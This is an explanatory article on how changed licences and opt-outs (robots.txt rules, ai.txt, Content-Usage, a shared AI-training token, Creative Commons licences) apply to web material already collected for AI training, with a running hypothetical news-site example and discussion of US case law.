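# Changed licences and opt-outs in AI training data: what can still be honoured after collection

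## How web material becomes training data, and where a change of mind arrives

AI developers train their models on large collections of text, images and code, much of it copied from the public web. Training is a long computation that adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts its training material well. The people who made or own the material sometimes change their minds about it afterwards. A newspaper may start refusing crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages automatically. A photographer may replace an open licence with a stricter one, or someone may withdraw consent to the use of their personal details. By then, other people may hold copies and may have trained models on them.

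A *consent signal* is any statement about whether others may use material, in a licence, a file, a web header, a registry or a form. Some consent signals legally bind the people who receive them, and others are only requests. An *opt-out* is a consent signal that refuses a use that would otherwise go ahead. Opting out of AI training is mostly a recent practice. According to *terms.txt* (2026), website restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost none of the text in a group of training corpora in April 2023 and more than 5 percent of it a year later.

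In a hypothetical case, a crawler copies a small news site's pages in March 2021, when the site places no restrictions on crawlers. The copy includes a photograph under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, a standard public licence that lets anyone reuse a work if they credit its maker. In June 2024 the site blocks AI crawlers and relabels the photograph "all rights reserved". In January 2025 a research group builds a dataset that draws on crawls from 2021. A developer trains a model on it in April 2025 and releases the weights that September. The site's refusal comes more than three years after the copying, but seven months before the group builds the dataset.

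### From page to model

Publication already involves two parties who may disagree. The rights holder, the person or firm that owns the copyright in a work, decides on the licence. The site's operator controls robots.txt, a file at the root of a website that lists which paths each crawler may fetch. If a freelancer took a photograph on the site, the freelancer can license it but cannot edit the site's robots.txt. Lawenda (2026) notes in *Who sets the consent signal?* that site owners often do not own the rights in what they publish, and that shop platforms and hosting companies often write robots.txt lines for thousands of sites at once.

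The crawler's operator decides which pages to request and whether to obey robots.txt. A site can set separate rules for each crawler, so blocking one leaves others free to fetch its pages. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) gives the examples of Googlebot, which serves Google Search, and CCBot, which belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies part of the web and gives the copies away. Common Crawl promises in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that CCBot will stop crawling any site whose robots.txt disallows it. It also says it usually archives a random subset of a site's pages, so the news site may be only partly archived.

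A *snapshot* is the stored result of one crawl, with its date. For a real snapshot that fits the example, CCBot fetched 2.7 billion pages between 24 February and 9 March 2021, about 280 tebibytes before compression, according to Common Crawl's *February/March 2021 crawl archive now available* (2021). Common Crawl stored robots.txt files alongside the pages, so a researcher today can still look up what a site allowed when the crawler visited. Anyone can download the pages in bulk, and Common Crawl now also mirrors its monthly archive on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets.

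Once a page has been collected, blocking the crawler and removing the copy are separate tasks. In June 2026, Digital Content Next, a trade body for US digital publishers, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop scraping and remove protected material from existing datasets (Southern, 2026, *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*). Common Crawl had accepted removal requests before; *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) mentions one from the New York Times. But people who have already downloaded from the archive do not receive these requests. In a post it has since marked obsolete, Common Crawl (2025) said it was publishing a list of the legal notices it had received because many downstream users did not know about them.

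A dataset builder starts from snapshots, filters out what it does not want, puts the rest in a uniform format and publishes the result. The builder is often a different organisation from the one that trains the model. For example, the image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on images from datasets curated by the non-profit LAION (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025, *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*). Builders also use one another's releases. A dataset made by filtering, cleaning or mixing earlier ones is a *derived dataset*, and a fixed, numbered release whose contents do not change is a *dataset version*. Longpre and colleagues found that large collections of datasets often lose the record of where each item came from. Without that record, nobody further along can tell which items came from the news site, even if they are willing to remove them.

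Image datasets often hold links and captions instead of pictures, so users copy the pictures later, when they download them from the links. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) audits one such dataset, CommonPool, whose links come from Common Crawl. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt, yet 353,000 of the robots.txt files in the audit had a rule naming it. The audit hypothesises that owners added the rule after Common Crawl had archived their pages, which is probably right. The dataset's links still point to those addresses. If the news photograph had entered a dataset this way, each user would download it afresh, and the copying would happen in 2025 instead of 2021.

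Once a dataset is public, other people download it. The builder can drop the news site from the next version, but it cannot edit the copies already downloaded. The most it can do is publish a *deletion list* of the records that users of earlier versions should remove, though those users may not read it.

The developer chooses the training data and saves the model's weights at intervals during training. Each saved state is a *checkpoint*. A developer can't delete an article from a checkpoint the way they would delete a row from a table. In *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL*, which summarises a September 2024 meeting of the Internet Architecture Board, a body that advises on the Internet's technical design, Nottingham and Krishnan (2026) report that every task uses the whole language model and that nobody can single out the input data behind a given use. A developer who wants the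 article gone can train again without it, or can try *unlearning*, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if some of its training data had never been used. No developer is likely to train again to remove one news site. Lee and colleagues put the price of a training run at six to eight figures in dollars, sometimes more, and training BLOOM, an open language model, took three and a half months on 384 graphics processors.

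A developer who keeps a model on its own servers and sells access can replace it at any time, but one who releases the weights cannot recall them. Even a restricted release may not stay restricted. Meta first gave the weights of its Llama model only to people who asked, and someone soon leaked them. Other developers then *fine-tune* released models, which means training them further on additional data. Lee and colleagues describe how LMSYS Org, a research group, made Vicuna from Llama and released that as well, so anyone with the equipment could develop it further. By late 2025, other developers could have built models from the one in the example without ever having heard of the news site.

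### Four things that go by the name of consent

With a licence, the rights holder permits something that copyright would otherwise forbid, usually on conditions. Dropping the licence ends the offer on the rights holder's own page. Whether people who already hold the work lose their permission depends on the licence's terms, and the terms of Creative Commons licences make them irrevocable. Relabelling the photograph in June 2024 therefore does not, by itself, cancel what the 2021 licence allowed.

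A *reservation of rights* is a condition on a legal exception, not on a permission that someone has granted. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive permits *text and data mining*, the automated analysis of text and data in digital form, on any work to which the miner has lawful access, unless the rights holder has reserved that use. Lawyers usually argue that this covers AI training. A rights holder who changes their mind can add a reservation, which removes the work from the exception. It is harder to say how this affects copies that miners have already made. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) objects to the whole arrangement on the ground that copyright is opt-in, meaning a user normally needs permission, whereas under this exception the rights holder's silence is enough.

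A preference signal is a request. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the Internet's technical standards, has a working group drafting a common vocabulary for such requests. In the current draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, Keller and Thomson (2026) write that whoever receives a preference "has a choice whether to follow" it, and they leave open whether, how and when anyone should. Changing a preference takes one edit, but the edit has an effect only if someone reads the new version and chooses to follow it. The group has not yet agreed on the text, including a passage under which anyone who distributes a trained model and wants to comply with the preferences on its training material would have to pass those preferences on with the model.

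The same line of text can be a preference signal in one country and a reservation of rights in another, which causes much of the confusion in this area. Keller and Thomson intend their vocabulary for use both where a preference creates legal duties and where it doesn't. When the news site's operator adds a rule against an AI crawler to robots.txt, that may only be a request. In the EU, the same rule may change what the law allows if it comes from the rights holder or someone acting for them.

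Consent to the use of personal data belongs to the person the data describe, who may own no copyright. If one of the 2021 articles quotes a local resident by name, the resident cannot change the licence on the photograph or the site's robots.txt. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a person can withdraw consent at any time. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, but later processing needs another legal basis. Withdrawal also does not change the copyright position.

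### Which date, whose job, which copies

At every stage, a change of mind raises three questions: which date's signal counts, who has to act on it, and which copies they can reach. For the news site in January 2025, the last two are fairly easy to answer. The dataset builder can act, but can reach only its own files, not the archive's or anyone else's. The first question has two competing answers.

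The *collection-time rule* applies the signal that was in force when the crawler fetched the copy. Illyes and Thomson (2026) propose this rule for usage preferences in robots.txt in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, a companion draft for the same working group. A change takes effect only after the crawler has read the new file and then fetched the page again. The news site's articles, which the crawler fetched in March 2021 without restriction, stay unrestricted. Read literally, the rule has the odd result that if a site blocks a crawler outright, its old pages never acquire the newer signal, because the crawler cannot fetch them again.

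The rule is attractive because a builder can check it. The archived robots.txt shows what the site allowed, and later edits do not affect a finished dataset. But the rule disadvantages people who published before they had any reason to object. Nottingham and Krishnan report that participants at the 2024 workshop worried that material with no stated preference, including work from before its creators had heard of large language models, remains open to uses they never foresaw. OpenAI did not announce its training crawler, GPTBot, until August 2023, so the absence of a rule against it in March 2021 is weak evidence that anyone had agreed to AI training.

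Under the *current-signal rule*, the signal that counts is the one in force when a builder assembles a dataset or a developer starts a training run, even for copies fetched earlier. The rule has been proposed and is also used in practice. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open language models from Swiss universities and a national computing centre. The developers applied the robots.txt opt-outs of January 2025 to older crawls as well, and released the models in September 2025. These dates nearly match those in the example. A builder who did the same would leave out the news site's articles.

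The rule helps people who opt out late, but it has gaps. The builder has to collect robots.txt again from every domain, and a domain may have changed hands in the intervening years. A robots.txt block also applies to a location, not to the work itself. If another site republished one of the 2021 articles, Nottingham and Krishnan's report implies that the news site's block does not cover that copy, because someone would have to state the preference again at the new address. A builder who looks at the photograph's page in January 2025 sees "all rights reserved" and cannot tell from that label that an earlier, irrevocable licence may still cover the 2021 copy.

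"Current" also needs a cut-off date. If the news site had waited until May 2025 to block AI crawlers, the developer would already have started training, and neither rule would have kept the articles out of that model. The builder could still drop the articles from the next dataset version, and the developer could leave them out of the next training run.

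## Robots.txt, ai.txt and newer web signals: when a change takes effect

Website operators usually refuse crawlers in robots.txt, and a refusal there takes effect only when a crawler next reads the file. RFC 9309, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes, Zeller and Sassman, 2022), is an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard that sets out how crawlers should read the file. Operators had been using the format for almost thirty years when it was published.

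### How a crawler reads the file

Suppose the news site's new file of June 2024 looks like this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/photos/

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

A crawler requests a site's robots.txt file before it requests any page. The file contains groups of rules, each starting with one or more User-agent lines. The crawler looks for its own *product token*, a short name chosen by its operator, such as GPTBot. If it finds the token, it obeys that group and ignores the group marked with an asterisk, which applies only to crawlers that the file does not name. If the file has neither group, the crawler may fetch everything. So when a company launches a crawler under a new name, the crawler can at first fetch whatever the asterisk group allows, even on sites that have blocked all the company's older crawlers by name.

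The crawler follows the longest rule in its group that matches the address it wants, regardless of the order of the lines. If a search crawler wants a page under `/archive/photos/`, both rules in the first group match, but the Allow rule is longer, so the crawler may fetch the page. If matching Allow and Disallow rules are equally long, the crawler should follow the Allow rule. If no rule matches, it may fetch the page.

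A crawler can reuse a saved copy of robots.txt, normally for no more than 24 hours. If a news site adds a block at noon on Monday, a crawler that read the old file at 11:59 can keep fetching pages until 11:59 on Tuesday without breaking the robots.txt standard.

When a crawler cannot read robots.txt, what it may fetch depends on the error. If the server reports that the file does not exist, the crawler may fetch everything, so an operator who deletes the file by accident has at most a day's protection. If the server fails, the crawler must assume that the whole site is off limits. If the failure lasts a long time (the standard gives 30 days as an example), the crawler may treat the file as missing or keep using its old copy.

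RFC 9309 covers only fetching. A crawler that obeys the June 2024 file stops requesting articles, but its operator can keep the articles from March 2021, pass them on, and train on them without breaking the standard. The RFC also warns that its rules are not a form of access control, so a crawler that ignores them meets no technical obstacle.

### Signals about later use

Several groups have created signals for what people may do with a page after fetching it. The signals differ in when they are read, which determines how much effect a late change can have.

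Spawning, a company that makes opt-out tools for artists, introduced ai.txt in 2023. The file sits at the root of a site and sets rules in the style of robots.txt, usually by file type. Spawning meant software to read it when somebody downloads media for training, which may be years after a crawler found the link. For image datasets made of links, this works like the current-signal rule, provided the developer's software checks for the file. If the news site had added an ai.txt file refusing training in June 2024, such software would have found the refusal when a developer downloaded the photograph in April 2025, even though the link dated from 2021. The file would not have helped with the articles, because the snapshot already holds their text and developers don't need to download it from the site again.

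An unrelated proposal to the IETF with the same name, *AI.TXT*, would reserve two addresses on every website for files called ai.txt and ai.json. Operators could use these files to state preferences about training, scraping, indexing and caching, along with licence terms and rules for particular agents. The two ai.txt files have different locations and formats, so publishing one does not publish the other.

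A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium wrote the TDM Reservation Protocol, or TDMRep, to give publishers a way to make the European reservation of rights. Publishers can put the reservation in a file on the server, in the header the server sends with each page, or in the page's code. A value of 1 reserves the rights and 0 does not. A crawler that stores the whole response also stores any reservation in the header or the page, so anyone who later opens the snapshot can find it without looking up a separate file.

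Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, published Content Signals in September 2025. It adds a line to robots.txt that states separate preferences for search, AI training and *AI input*, which means giving a page to a model while it answers a question. The proposal also went to the IETF as *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025), a draft due to expire in April 2026.

The IETF's AI Preferences working group has its own line, Content-Usage. Illyes and Thomson specify that an operator can put it in robots.txt, for the whole site or for particular paths, or in the header sent with a page. The words after the colon come from the vocabulary of Keller and Thomson, which has three categories: training, AI use and search. Each category is read as allowed, disallowed or unknown. If an operator writes `Train-AI=n` with capitals, programs will not recognise it, and the result is "unknown".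 The search category overrides the others, so if a site allows search and disallows training, a search company may still train models on its pages, provided it uses those models only for search.

| Signal | Example | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spawning's ai.txt | `Disallow: *.jpg` | A company's own convention, which no standards body has adopted |
| *AI.TXT* | A file at `/.well-known/ai.txt` | First version of a proposal to the IETF |
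| TDMRep | `tdm-reservation: 1` | Final report of a community group (2024), not a W3C standard |
| Content Signals | `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no` | A Cloudflare convention; the 2025 IETF draft had an expiry date of 4 April 2026 |
| Content-Usage | `Content-Usage: train-ai=n` | Working-group draft, fifth revision, August 2026 |

Content-Usage is the strongest candidate to become a standard, but its draft is behind schedule. The history on the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page shows that the group moved its deadline for submitting the draft from August 2025 to August 2026, and it has missed the new date too.

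The meaning of the line is also still changing. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that participants preferred a definition of AI training that covered AI models in general. In the September draft, Keller and Thomson restrict it to training that modifies a generative model. A site that wrote `train-ai=n` in the spring now refuses less, though its file has not changed.

### A new preference needs two fetches

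Under Section 3.3 of Illyes and Thomson's draft, Content-Usage preferences in robots.txt apply at the time of collection. Updates "do not retroactively apply", so a new preference takes effect for a page only when a crawler fetches the updated file and then the page.

Suppose that Content-Usage had existed in June 2024 and that the news site had added `train-ai=n` instead of blocking anyone. A crawler with a day-old copy of robots.txt could fetch a few more articles without picking up the refusal. If it then fetched one of the 2021 articles again in September 2024, the new copy would carry the refusal but the March 2021 copy would not. The research group that builds its dataset in January 2025 from 2021 crawls could include the article and still comply with section 3.3, even though the archive also holds a copy of the same text with a refusal attached.

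Keller and Thomson say that when statements conflict, the most restrictive one applies. They wrote this rule for statements made by different methods or different parties, and they do not discuss statements from different dates. They define an asset as a digital file or stream of data, so two copies fetched three years apart are probably two assets, each with its own preference.

In the running example, the news site blocks the crawlers, so they never return to collect a newer preference. The block itself does not count as a preference, because Illyes and Thomson attach no usage preference to a path that a crawler may not fetch. This follows from the working group's decision, confirmed in April 2026, to keep permission to fetch separate from preferences about use. The site had stated no preference in 2021, so its recorded preference remains "unknown" permanently. Illyes and Thomson do not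 draw this conclusion themselves, but their text is hard to read any other way. Keller and Thomson take no position on how to treat an unknown preference. A site that had first allowed training and later blocked every crawler would be worse off, because its old permission would stand.

To record a refusal, the news site would have to let the crawlers back in, publish `train-ai=n`, wait for them to fetch every article again, and then restore the block. A crawler like CCBot, which usually takes a random subset of a site's pages, might never fetch them all again. The site can't attach a new preference to a page it has deleted.

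One decent reason for the rule is that HTTP, the protocol that browsers and crawlers use to request pages, already treats this kind of header as a description of the particular copy that the server sent. Illyes and Thomson say that preferences in the Content-Usage header attach to the content of a message and not to the address it came from, so reading robots.txt the same way keeps the two methods consistent. The rule also preserves refusals as well as permissions. If a site refuses training and a new owner of the domain later allows it, the old copies keep the old refusal. If only the current signal counted, somebody could buy an abandoned domain and open its former owner's work to training by editing one line.

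The main argument against the rule is that it lets the crawler's operator decide when a refusal takes effect, because a refusal only counts once the crawler returns. A company that already holds a good copy of a site has little reason to collect a new one with a refusal attached. The rule also does the least for the strongest objectors, because it records an objection from someone who allows crawling but asks for no training, and none from someone who blocks every crawler.

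Both sides have a point. Section 3.3 is a sensible way to record which preference came with which copy, and a builder could hardly do without such a record, but it is a weak guide to whether a builder should use an old copy today. Neither draft stops a builder from checking current files as well, as the developers of Apertus did.

### The shared token of October 2026

Most AI companies do not yet act on any of these newer lines, and Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, points to a practical reason: Google's software for reading robots.txt drops lines it does not recognise. On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a draft to the IETF that avoids the problem by adding no new kind of line. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces Kelley's example:

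```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line is a *policy token*, which stands for a use of the pages and is not the name of any crawler. A Disallow rule under it means "do not train on these pages", but crawlers may still fetch them. As in the rest of the file, the longest matching rule applies, so this site refuses training on everything except its press kit.

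Unlike in ordinary robots.txt rules, the asterisk group never applies to the `__usage_ai-training` token, so a file without a group for that token states no training preference. As Sasson notes, this means no robots.txt file already in use states one. The news site that blocked GPTBot and CCBot in June 2024 would have to edit its file again.

Kelley's draft is an individual submission and has no formal standing at the IETF. Cooper (2026, *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*) notes that the working group has adopted the vocabulary and Content-Usage drafts but has not yet considered Kelley's. Cooper thinks this may not matter much, because the token could become the usual signal once the largest companies read it.

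Those companies are starting at different times. Microsoft will honour the token from 1 February 2027, and Google plans to in early 2027. OpenAI promises support "in the coming months" in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*. Kelley wrote that Anthropic had already begun building support but gave no date. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that Meta has made no commitment.

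Google will also apply the shared token to more than training. Google's own token, Google-Extended, controls both the training of future Gemini models and *grounding*, which means supplying pages to a model while it answers. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*, quotes Google's John Mueller explaining that if a site refuses training with the shared token and does not mention Google-Extended, Google will act as if the site had disallowed Google-Extended. A publisher that only wants to refuse training will therefore also drop out of grounded answers in the Gemini apps, unless it adds a line that specifically allows Google-Extended, which would allow Gemini training too. Google Search is not affected.

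Microsoft separates AI training from grounding, which is the use of web pages to support AI answers, but it is also retiring an older opt-out, so some sites will have to act to keep their current protection. The NoArchive tag originally asked search engines not to show a stored copy of a page. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining noarchive*, describes how Google dropped the tag in 2024 and Bing turned it into a way to keep pages out of its Copilot assistant and out of training. NoArchive and a related tag, NoCache, will stop working for either purpose on 1 March 2027. Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, reports that sites still using the old tags can set a temporary grounding preference from 15 December 2026, which expires on 30 September 2027.

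Sasson found that once Microsoft detects a new preference anywhere on a site, it ignores the old tags everywhere on that site. An operator who converts ten pages as a trial therefore removes the protection from all the others. After 1 March, pages with no new preference default to allowing grounding, and a publisher who updates a page late has to wait until Microsoft crawls it again. The two-fetch delay therefore also affects sites that had already opted out.

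None of the four companies has promised to apply the token to pages it has already collected. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the long passage of Google's post that Schwartz quotes mentions those pages. Microsoft is the most specific, saying it will honour the new preferences as it crawls, which is the collection-time rule. Applying the token to stored pages as well would be easy. Crawlers may read robots.txt even on a site that blocks them from everything else, so a company could look up the token for every site in its stored data before each training run. With the token, unlike Content-Usage, a site could in principle block a crawler and still tell its operator not to train on the old pages.

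Abu-Fadel reports that Paul Bannister of Raptive, which sells advertising for online publishers, called the token "window dressing" and noted that the companies have not promised to stop buying data from other scrapers or using Common Crawl. This is the strongest objection for anyone who opts out late, because old copies mostly come from sources like these. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, objects that training stays permitted unless a site refuses it. Kelley's draft treats silence as no preference, but if a company trains whenever it finds no refusal, the result will be the one Springer describes.

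Abu-Fadel also cites a figure from the analytics firm ScalePost that only 0.15 percent of the roughly one billion requests the four companies' crawlers made to more than 50 publisher properties in 30 days were for robots.txt. This is no evidence that the companies are slow to notice changes. It amounts to about 1.5 million requests, or up to a thousand per property per day on average, and a crawler that keeps a copy for 24 hours needs only one per property per day. However, the average could hide crawlers that never request the file.

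### What the signals are worth in US law

In the European Union, a rights holder can remove a work from the text and data mining exception with a machine-readable refusal. US law has no equivalent, so a publisher whose signal is ignored has to base a claim on other rules.

Ziff Davis, which publishes PCMag and Mashable, argued that OpenAI violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act by scraping pages that robots.txt disallowed. The act forbids people to circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal court in Manhattan, dismissed the claim, reasoning that a robots.txt file is only a request that crawlers stay away, much like a "keep off the grass" sign. The same reasoning would apply to the newer signals, which are also requests, but not to a password or a paywall.

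In an older case, *Healthcare Advocates v. Harding* (2007), a federal court in Pennsylvania did accept that a robots.txt file was an access control. Healthcare Advocates had added the file to its site in 2003 so that the Internet Archive would stop showing old copies of its pages. At the time, the Archive applied a site's current file to its stored copies, an early example of the current-signal rule. The court accepted the file as an access control in that setting because the Archive's own servers enforced it. The company still lost, because the court found that nobody had circumvented the file. A signal may therefore gain legal weight when the holder of the copies builds it into its systems, which a publisher can't make happen alone.

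Courts have also considered whether a site that gives no signal has implicitly licensed copying. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a federal court in Nevada held that an author who knew about the NoArchive tag and left it off had given Google an implied licence to show stored copies of his pages. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), a court in New York refused to infer a licence to copy news stories from the absence of a robots.txt block. The Nevada reasoning depends on the owner knowing about both the use and how to refuse it. That would be hard to show for the news site in March 2021, more than two years before OpenAI announced GPTBot.

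*Parker v. Yahoo!* (2008) is the closest case to a change of mind. A federal court in Pennsylvania found that an author had impliedly allowed search engines to store and show copies of his work, but let him pursue a claim over copies they kept showing after he sued. An implied licence that nobody has paid for can be withdrawn. If the news site's silence in 2021 amounted to a licence, the block of June 2024 is good evidence that the licence had ended, and the developer who trained in April 2025 would have needed another justification for any copies it made then. The developer would argue that training is fair use, which US law allows without permission. In June 2025 two federal judges in California accepted that argument for training on books, on the facts before them. Where it succeeds, the signal doesn't affect the copyright claim, whatever its date.

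The remaining option is contract law. Many sites forbid scraping in their terms of service, but a crawler that never creates an account may never have agreed to them. In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled for Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, because Meta's terms did not bar it from collecting public pages while logged out. In November 2022 a judge had found that the scraping company hiQ breached LinkedIn's user agreement, but hiQ had been a LinkedIn user and its contractors had used fake accounts. An appeals court had already held in the same dispute that scraping public profiles probably did not violate the federal law against computer hacking.

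In April 2026, members of the IETF working group argued over whether their drafts should let a site's terms override conflicting machine-readable preferences. Some objected that terms a site imposes on its own differ from a negotiated agreement, and one objected that the IETF has no mandate to rank legal instruments. Keller and Thomson's September draft leaves the matter to the applicable law.

Even terms that bind a scraper may not control what it copies. In May 2024 Judge William Alsup dismissed a suit by X, formerly Twitter, against Bright Data, reasoning that X could not use state contract law to create its own version of copyright over posts whose copyright belonged to its users. The news site would have the same problem with the photograph if a freelancer took it and kept the rights.

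## Creative Commons licences: what "irrevocable" does and does not settle

A website's terms may not control the photograph in the running example, but a licence from its owner can. Suppose a freelancer took the photograph, chose the Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY) it carried in March 2021, and later asked for the "all rights reserved" label it carried in June 2024. Creative Commons, the non-profit that writes the licences, made them irrevocable, so the freelancer cannot cancel a valid licence. Irrevocability does not settle whether a dataset builder complied with the licence, can prove that it existed, or needed it at all.

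### The clauses that matter

Under section 2(a)(1) of Creative Commons' *Attribution 4.0 International*, the current version of the licence, the licensor gives everyone irrevocable permission to copy, share and adapt the work, worldwide and free of charge. Under section 6(a), the permission lasts as long as the copyright, usually until decades after the photographer's death.

Recipients of the photograph cannot sublicense it, meaning pass their own permission on to someone else. Instead, under section 2(a)(5), each recipient automatically receives an offer from the licensor on the same terms. A research group that gets the photograph from a crawl archive therefore has its permission from the freelancer, not the archive. The archive may not add terms that restrict what the licence allows.

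Under Section 6(c), the licensor may offer the work on other terms or stop distributing it at any time, but doing so "will not terminate this Public License". The Scholarly Kitchen's *Can You Revoke a Creative Commons License?* (2022) treats this freedom as a complication for the idea that the licences are irrevocable. The complication is small, because the licensor can remove the work from their own page but has no say over copies that other people hold.

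Anyone who breaks the licence's conditions loses it automatically, without notice, while everyone else keeps theirs. Under section 6(b), the violator gets it back by fixing the problem within 30 days of discovering it. After that, only the licensor can restore it. According to the Creative Commons FAQ, versions before 4.0 have no automatic reinstatement, and downloading the work again does not produce a new licence.

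### The photograph in 2021 and in 2025

A university lab that downloaded the photograph under CC BY in 2021 can go on using it under those terms until the copyright expires.

The research group that finds the photograph in January 2025, in a 2021 snapshot, almost certainly has the same permission. *License revocation*, a policy page of Wikipedia's media library, Wikimedia Commons, says people who get access to a work later can still use it under the old licence, even after the library has deleted its own copy. A contract lawyer might object that an offer normally lapses if it is withdrawn before acceptance, and the group had accepted nothing by June 2024. But the group receives its offer with the copy, and a court could uphold the objection only by giving section 6(c) almost no effect.

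The developer in April 2025 might instead download a new copy of the file from the news site, where it is now labelled "all rights reserved". The old licence probably still applies, because the legal code defines the licensed material as the work, not a particular file. Creative Commons similarly says that if a photographer licenses a low-resolution copy, someone who receives the high-resolution version may use it under that licence too, provided the law treats the copies as one work. But the developer would need to know about the 2021 licence, which the page no longer mentions.

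Removing a licence can work in practice. Plagiarism Today's *Can You Revoke a Creative Commons License?* (2014) points out that many licensed works, perhaps most, are never reused. If nobody has a copy with the old label, nobody is likely to rely on it. Web archives weaken that protection by keeping the old label along with the old page.

A breach of the licence can also give a withdrawal legal force. Suppose the lab published the photograph in a dataset in 2022 without crediting the freelancer, who complains in February 2025. If the lab first learns of the mistake from the complaint and adds the credit within 30 days, its licence returns even if the freelancer objects. If it takes 45 days, the freelancer can refuse to restore the licence. Either way, the lab may owe damages for the period without a credit. Breaches like this are probably common, because large collections often lose the record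 of where each item came from. People who obtained the photograph through the lab's dataset still have their own licence offer from the freelancer.

A licensor who regrets the licence does have one smaller right. Under section 3(a)(3), the freelancer can ask users to remove the credit, and they must do so as far as is reasonably practicable. This removes the freelancer's name from the dataset but not the photograph.

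### What irrevocability leaves open

Somebody who relies on a licence may have to prove that it existed. In *Bourne v. Walt Disney* (1995), a US federal appeals court put that burden on the alleged licensee, who is better placed to produce the evidence. If both sides accept that a licence existed and dispute only its scope, the copyright owner has to show that the use fell outside it. A stored copy of the March 2021 page, with the licence notice beside the photograph, would be good evidence for the research group. If the group had kept only the image file and its web address, it would have little to show except a live page marked "all rights reserved". Even an archived notice can be ambiguous, because a Creative Commons badge at the foot of a page may cover the articles but not a freelancer's pictures.

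The person who applied the licence may also have had no right to do so. Licensors can license only the rights they have authority over, and under section 5(a) they give no warranty of title. Perhaps the freelancer had sold the site permission to publish the photograph once, and an editor put CC BY on every page without asking. In that case there was never a valid licence to revoke, and the new label in June 2024 is a correction. Authors can make the same mistake with their own work. Creative Commons notes that collecting societies in several countries, including France and Germany, take over their members' rights, so a member may be unable to grant the licence.

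The research group cannot tell from the page whether a new label corrects a mistake or reflects a change of mind. If it dismisses every relabelling as legally void, it will sometimes keep a work that was never validly licensed. In the United States, a copier who trusts a false licence can still infringe copyright, although good faith can reduce the damages. The group therefore has a practical reason to take a new label seriously, whatever section 6(c) provides.

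Other works only look relicensed. A site redesign may drop the licence badge, or a new footer may claim all rights in everything on the page. Wikimedia Commons warns that removing a licence tag does not revoke the licence, and it tries to keep old tags for that reason. The owner may also sell the photograph under a commercial licence alongside the free one. If the freelancer retouches the photograph substantially and publishes the result with all rights reserved, the new terms cover what the retouching added, while the 2021 version stays under CC BY.

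People both overestimate and underestimate these limits. King's *Gentle Reminder about Creative Commons Licenses* quotes a letter in which a public library declared every earlier licence on a photo revoked, including the Creative Commons one, and requested the photo's removal within seven days. King points out that the library could not revoke the Creative Commons licence.

CC BY does not license the privacy or publicity rights of the people in a picture. In 2019 IBM released *Diversity in Faces*, a set of annotations for about a million Creative Commons photographs from Flickr, to support research on face recognition. Illinois residents sued under the state's biometric privacy law, and in 2020 a federal judge let the main claims go ahead. A photographer's copyright licence is no defence to such claims. Licensors do agree, under section 2(b)(1), not to assert their own privacy rights against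 uses that the licence allows. Creative Commons gives the example of a self-portrait, whose maker cannot later invoke privacy to stop its distribution, though a stranger in the background still could.

### When the conditions apply to training

All of this matters only if the developer needs a licence. Under sections 2(a)(2) and 8(a), the licence imposes no conditions on a use that the law allows without permission. If a US court finds that training on the photograph was fair use, the developer doesn't need the 2021 grant and doesn't have to give credit. The EU's mining exception works similarly until the rights holder reserves their rights, but a developer who loses the exception can still rely on the licence. The only effect of the freelancer's reservation might then be that the attribution condition applies.

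Where a developer does need the licence, Creative Commons says that some conditions apply only when someone shares the work, or an adaptation of it, with the public, while the NonCommercial condition applies to every use that needs permission. It also offers stricter advice for developers who want to avoid any risk, but warns that following it will often mean doing more than the law requires.

| Condition | When it applies | The cautious advice for AI developers |
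|---|---|---|
| Attribution (BY) | Public sharing of the work or an adaptation | Link to the source of the training dataset, and credit the work itself where a system can trace an output to it |
| ShareAlike (SA) | Public sharing of an adaptation | Release models and outputs based on the work under the same licence |
| NonCommercial (NC) | Any use that needs copyright permission | Avoid commercial gain at every stage, from copying the data to sharing the model |
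| NoDerivatives (ND) | Public sharing of an adaptation | Leave the work out of the training data |

A company that trains privately on the freelancer's photograph doesn't have to credit anyone, but a builder who publishes the image in a dataset does. Publishing only a link doesn't count as sharing the photograph. Released weights are harder to assess because a model can memorise part of its training material, and Creative Commons notes that the only way to find out whether it has is to look for outputs substantially similar to the original. *Generative AI and Creative Commons Licences* lists tracing copyright-relevant uses during training as one of the fundamental difficulties with ShareAlike works.

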